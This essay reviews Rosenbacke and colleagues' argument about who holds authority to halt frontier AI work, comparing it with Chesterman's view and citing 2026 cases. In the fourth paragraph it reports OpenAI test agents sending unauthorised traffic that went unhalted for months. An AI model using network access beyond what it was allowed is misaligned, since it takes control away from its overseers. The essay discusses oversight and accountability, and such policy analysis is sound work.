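Rosenbacke and colleagues think the debate has too many plans and too few people with the authority to refuse. They argue that companies, investors and governments are giving up human control one delegation at a time, and that nobody is taking it away. Under their definition, humans have control when identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time, and must answer for failing to do so. They don't count warning, auditing or publishing a report as control.

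They would put three questions to everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier systems:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An adequate answer to who controls frontier AI would include a name, a date, a number, and either a way to halt the work that someone has used or tested or an admission that no one has. Each important decision would have a named owner. Each laboratory would have an internal supervisor, whom it could not pay or dismiss, with the power to halt certain training runs, releases and uses of agents. It would also publish how long it took to build a system and how long independent experts took to check it. Publishing these times is the first step, and one company could do it without waiting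 for the others.

In 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon, the Commerce Department stopped Fable, and Beijing had Meta's purchase of Manus undone. These events do not support the claim that nobody can say no. But the Fable order shows why the definition requires more than a refusal, since the officials behind it were not accountable for any mistake.

The claim is much stronger for decisions inside a company. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, but the company did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. No outsider had the authority to halt the tests in the meantime. Evaluators now work inside OpenAI and Anthropic, but they still lack the authority to halt tests.

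Chesterman's explanation differs from that of Rosenbacke and colleagues. He argues that states keep formidable powers over markets, chips and companies, while a few private firms decide what to build and how fast. They have different incentives and no common plan. One of his examples is the Biden administration's control on exporting model weights, which the next administration abandoned. Its officials could have refused such exports but preferred not to. Naming whoever made that decision would have made it easier to criticise but probably would not have changed it.

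OpenAI's board in 2023 comes closer to an institution that could not refuse. It had named members and the legal power to act, but pressure from staff forced it to reverse its dismissal of Altman. An institution can therefore meet the formal requirements for a stop and still be unable to enforce one.

The evidence for starting with one small rule is also limited. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older mechanisms, from the football referee to the bank supervisor, and found that almost all began that way. But they chose mechanisms that people still remember, so the list cannot show how many small rules never grew into lasting mechanisms. They call the examples "principles, not proof", and disclose that three members of the group work on tools for this kind of decision review.

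Their most useful proposal may be the rule that would accompany the two published times. Under it, a laboratory would say in advance which checks it must finish before starting the next consequential step. Outsiders could then see whether unanswered questions about one model were piling up while the company trained another. Amodei's promise to pace development does not let them see this. But a company that adopted a binding rule alone could fall behind its rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that even a contract would bind only willing companies, and that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems will need legislation.
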